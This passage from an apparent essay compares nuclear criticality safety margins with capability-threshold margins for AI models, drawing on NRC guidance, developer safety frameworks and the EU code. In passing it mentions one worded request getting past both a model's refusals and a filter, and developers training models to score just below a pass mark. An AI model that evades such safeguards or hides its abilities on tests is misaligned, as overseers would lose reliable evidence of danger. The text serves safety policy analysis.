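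The NRC does not accept a statistical argument for any particular fixed margin. Statistics can describe the scatter in the benchmark results, but they cannot reveal an error that affects the new tank and none of the benchmarks. The staff therefore have to use judgement, and they acknowledge that one of the industry's names for the margin is "arbitrary margin".

A system with a large margin in k can still be unsafe. The staff's example is a vessel of dry uranium oxide powder, which may be far below critical until water gets in. Natural uranium in ordinary water is the opposite case, because its k can be close to 1 but can never exceed it. Engineers therefore also have to consider how easily conditions could change. The same question applies to an AI model with a low test score, because a better set-up may raise the score sharply, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

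### Favourable errors and unfamiliar materials

Suppose that the program instead gives an average of 1.010 for critical assemblies, so its results are too high. If the engineers added this bias to the limit, the permitted k in the example would be 0.950. The NRC generally requires them to treat the bias as zero, which gives 0.940. According to its 2006 guidance, this is because adding the bias would loosen the limit without a clear understanding of why the program errs. For instance, two mistakes in the nuclear data might partly cancel in the benchmarks but not in a tank with different proportions of the same materials.

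The argument is not conclusive. In its 2025 guidance, NRC points out that underestimating an unfavourable bias is as dangerous as overestimating a favourable one, and that the remedy for both is to use benchmarks that closely resemble the system. The industry standard permits the credit when the benchmarks are close enough. NRC reserves the right to decide case by case and wants to know what causes the bias.

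AI developers could be similarly tempted to raise the score at which they stop, because written biology tests overestimated what novices achieved in the laboratory trial. But newer models no longer give some of the bad advice that held those novices back, so a higher stopping score based on 2025 models could have been unsafe by 2026.

Benchmarks also cover a limited range of materials, shapes and neutron energies. Outside that range, the engineers have to subtract a further margin. The NRC considers an extrapolation of 5 to 10% large, and above 10% it generally expects the engineers to add new benchmark experiments. Adding a few experiments is not enough if the engineers average them with the rest, because the average will obscure whatever is different about the new cases.

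Forecasts for AI models often extend over a factor of 100 or 1,000 in training compute. This range is not directly comparable with the percentages used in nuclear engineering, since a tenfold increase in compute may change a model less than a small amount of water changes a tank of uranium. But nuclear engineers can check how similar an experiment is to the planned system. One program calculates a correlation between the two. NRC staff treat 0.95 or more as very high similarity and do not accept anything below 0.90 as evidence of high similarity. AI developers have no accepted equivalent for judging whether past models are similar enough to future ones to support a forecast.

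Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving an uncertain feature out of the calculation. If no benchmark contains a certain neutron absorber, they calculate k as if the absorber were missing. This gives a higher k, and if it is still below the limit, they do not need to know how well the absorber works. AI testers do something similar when they test a model without its safety filters, because if the unprotected model is not dangerous, it does not matter how well the filters work.

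### The double-contingency principle

A limit on k does not help if one mistake can take a system past it. Designers of nuclear plants therefore follow the double-contingency principle, under which a criticality accident should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". DOE's *Definitions And Acronyms* quotes this recommendation from the American Nuclear Society's standard.

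NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) explains the terms "unlikely", "independent" and "concurrent". A change is unlikely if people expect it to happen rarely or never during the life of the plant. Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely, which usually rules out relying on two checks by the same person or with the same equipment. They are concurrent if the effect of the first lasts until the second occurs, even if they happen months apart.

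This last point makes quick detection valuable. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail once every ten years. If nobody notices a failure for a year, both will be out of action at the same time about once every 50 years. If the staff find and repair each failure within a day, this will happen about once every 18,000 years.

Designers cannot meet the principle just by counting safeguards. According to the NRC's *NMSS-0021*, inspectors at plants that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion found that operators were counting "unlikely events" as one of the two changes without having specific controls to make them unlikely.

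When an AI developer relies on a model's refusals and a separate filter, the two count as one safeguard if the same cleverly worded request can get past both. The filter is more likely to be independent of the model's refusals if it uses a different model trained on different data.

### An illustrative margin for an AI model

The nuclear formula can be adapted to AI. Suppose a developer believes that models become dangerous at 180 points on a capability index. The index rises by 15 points a year, and the developer tests its best model every three months, so a model can gain 3.75 points between tests. The developer allows 3 points for abilities that better elicitation would bring out, and 2 points for measurement error. All of these numbers are invented, although the rate of progress is close to the 14 points a year estimated earlier for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The alarm should then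 go off at

180 − 3.75 − 3 − 2 = 171.25.

The alarm threshold is 171.25, which is 8.75 points below the danger line of 180, or seven months of progress. If a model scores just under the threshold, the developer carries on. Three months later, the next model scores 175 and sets off the alarm. If both errors are as large as the developer allowed for, that model's true level is 180, so it has just reached the danger line.

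That leaves no time to respond. If the developer needs two months to install stronger safeguards, it has to add another 2.5 points. The table shows how the margin changes with this and other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Margin (index points) | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.75 | 7 |
| Tests every month | 6.25 | 5 |
| Tests every six months | 12.5 | 10 |
| Progress twice as fast | 12.5 | 5 |
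| Two months needed to respond | 11.25 | 9 |

A developer that pays for more frequent tests can use a smaller margin, which makes caution less burdensome. If progress speeds up without the developer noticing, the old margin becomes too small. At 30 points a year, the original 8.75-point margin would cover only three and a half months of progress.

The allowance for elicitation corresponds to the nuclear bias, because weak elicitation makes scores too low. A developer could estimate it from older models by comparing each model's score at release with the best score anyone later got from it. If the differences averaged 3 points but sometimes reached 7, an allowance of 3 would often be too small. Nuclear engineers account for this kind of variation by subtracting the uncertainty as well as the bias.

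The example also has no fixed margin for unknown errors, although AI developers need one more than nuclear engineers do. AI developers have no benchmark models known to be exactly at the dangerous threshold, so the figure of 180 could be wrong by more than all the other terms combined.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

A margin works only if some measurable sign appears far enough before the danger. In the example, the sign is the index itself, and the developer assumes that the dangerous ability arrives at the same overall score for every model. But if the developer trains its next model heavily on computer security, that model might become dangerous at 172 points instead of 180. The alarm would then come only 0.75 points before the danger, which is less than three weeks at the usual rate of progress.

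Success on an easier version of the dangerous task would be a more specific warning sign. Suppose that in four earlier families of models, the easier task became possible 12, 10, 9 and 5 points before the harder one. The average gap of 9 points is slightly more than the 8.75 that the developer needs, but the gap in the last family was only 5, and progress between tests could use up 3.75 of those points. A cautious developer would plan for a gap of 5 points or less, because four families are too few to show how short the gap can get.

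Gaps measured within a single training run can be shorter still. In Howe's experiments with tiny models, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability. If that held for a run in which the ability appeared on day 100, the developer would have about 16 days of warning. A team that tested only every three months could easily discover the alarm and the ability in the same test.

Howe advises developers to measure the gap again after any change to the training recipe that could affect the timing. Companies change their recipes with almost every major model, so they would have to remeasure nearly every time. Howe also notes that some abilities weaken again later in training. A developer could therefore be wrong to cancel an alarm because the warning sign had faded.

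Finding no sign of a harmful ability is only weak evidence that a model lacks it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability. A developer that waits for positive evidence of danger will therefore tend to act late. Several companies have instead acted as soon as their tests could no longer show that such an ability was absent.

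### What developers have done

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, contained a margin much like the one in the example. Anthropic planned to set the warning threshold at the abilities of a model with one sixth of the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) that a dangerous model would need. The policy required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

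A model just below that alarm could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 for all other errors. At the rate used in the section on self-sustaining acceleration, 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, the whole margin is about 12 points. Growth between tests could use up 9 of these, leaving less than 3 for weak elicitation and measurement error together, compared with the 5 allowed in the example above.

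Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the current version dates from February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under this exception, whether the company stops depends on what other companies do as well as on how dangerous the model is.

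Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. It sets a lower "alert threshold" for each level, so that a model triggers the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The 3.75-point margin in the example follows the same reasoning, although the framework does not give its margin as a number. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

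An alert of this kind does not have to stop development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that a developer must report and those that would trigger a pause. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes company policies that call for stronger protections as a model approaches more dangerous levels, and argues that notifying regulators early gives them time to prepare. A false alarm then leads to some extra testing and a notice to the government, so developers can set the first threshold cautiously.

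OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous ability. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated "High", and also during development if the model is rated "Critical". OpenAI has applied the High rating as a precaution. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

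OpenAI applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached Critical. Two days later, the company began a limited release, with safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

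Acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for confirmation brought the stronger controls forward by up to 25 days. That was clearly worthwhile, but it was not the kind of margin in the example, because Astra existed by 7 August and may already have been past the threshold. The first Critical rating in cybersecurity came less than seven months after the first precautionary High rating, so a developer with a seven-month margin would have had to start preparing for Critical at about the time OpenAI first used the High rating.

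The margin of a rule based on "cannot rule out" also depends on the quality of the tests. With good tests, a developer can show that a model is safe until it gets quite close to the danger threshold. With poor tests, an honest developer can rule out very little and should raise the alarm much earlier. But a careless developer could treat a low score on a poor test as proof of safety, which would leave no margin.

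### What the EU code asks for

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security calls for developers of the most capable models to divide each serious risk into tiers, defined by measurable levels of capability where possible. For each risk, at least one tier must be above any level the developer's model has reached.

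The developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Comparing these forecasts with the outcomes would gradually build the record of past errors that AI forecasting lacks.

The developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code lists sources of error that the margin should cover, such as capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and users getting around the safeguards. The first two correspond to terms in the illustrative margin. The code also mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments, and reviewing it is the AI equivalent of checking a program against benchmarks.

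The code does not say how large the margin should be, and a single number would make little sense for risks as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The NRC also deals with very different plants, but it sets a minimum margin of 0.02 for the ones its guidance covers. A similar minimum for AI, such as three months of progress at the recent rate, would be easy to state, but nobody could yet show that three months was enough.

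### Vague lines and who draws them

A safety margin such as 8.75 points can be subtracted only from a numerical threshold. One of the Anthropic thresholds quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has no number: it is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The assessment gave Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds in quantitative terms. It found that one threshold for AI research was quite precise, but that the company had not explained how it would measure this. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* noted that xAI had named the tests it would use but had not decided which scores would trigger a particular response.

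A developer can describe the harm in words and also publish, in advance, the test result at which it will act. Developers can object that an exact number would give a false sense of precision, and that a test that is easy to score may be a poor guide to harm, as the laboratory trial showed. A fixed pass mark would also give them a reason to train or test their models to stay just below it. These are good reasons not to define danger by a test score alone, but they don't justify abandoning scores altogether. If the test turns out to be a poor guide, the developer can replace it and explain why.

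Setting nuclear limits also requires judgement, as the term "arbitrary margin" suggests, but only about how far below k = 1 to stay. In AI, the danger threshold is itself a matter of judgement, so a developer under commercial pressure can adjust either the threshold or the margin.

Letting developers set their own thresholds creates a conflict of interest. Developers can argue that they know their models best, and that outsiders often lack the access needed to test a model during development. This justifies letting them propose the thresholds and run many of the tests, but someone else could still approve the result. At nuclear plants, the operator proposes a safety margin and does the calculations, and the law requires a margin that the regulator has approved.

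Independent approval matters most when a margin becomes expensive. The NRC's staff wrote their 2006 guidance partly because plants wanted smaller margins, which can allow them to store and process more fuel. Engineers were also replacing cautious assumptions in their calculations with more realistic ones, which removed some of the unstated protection that the cautious assumptions had provided. The staff responded by asking for more evidence for smaller margins. AI companies face similar pressure to reduce their margins whenever a competitor is about to release a better model, but most of them can relax their rules without outside approval.
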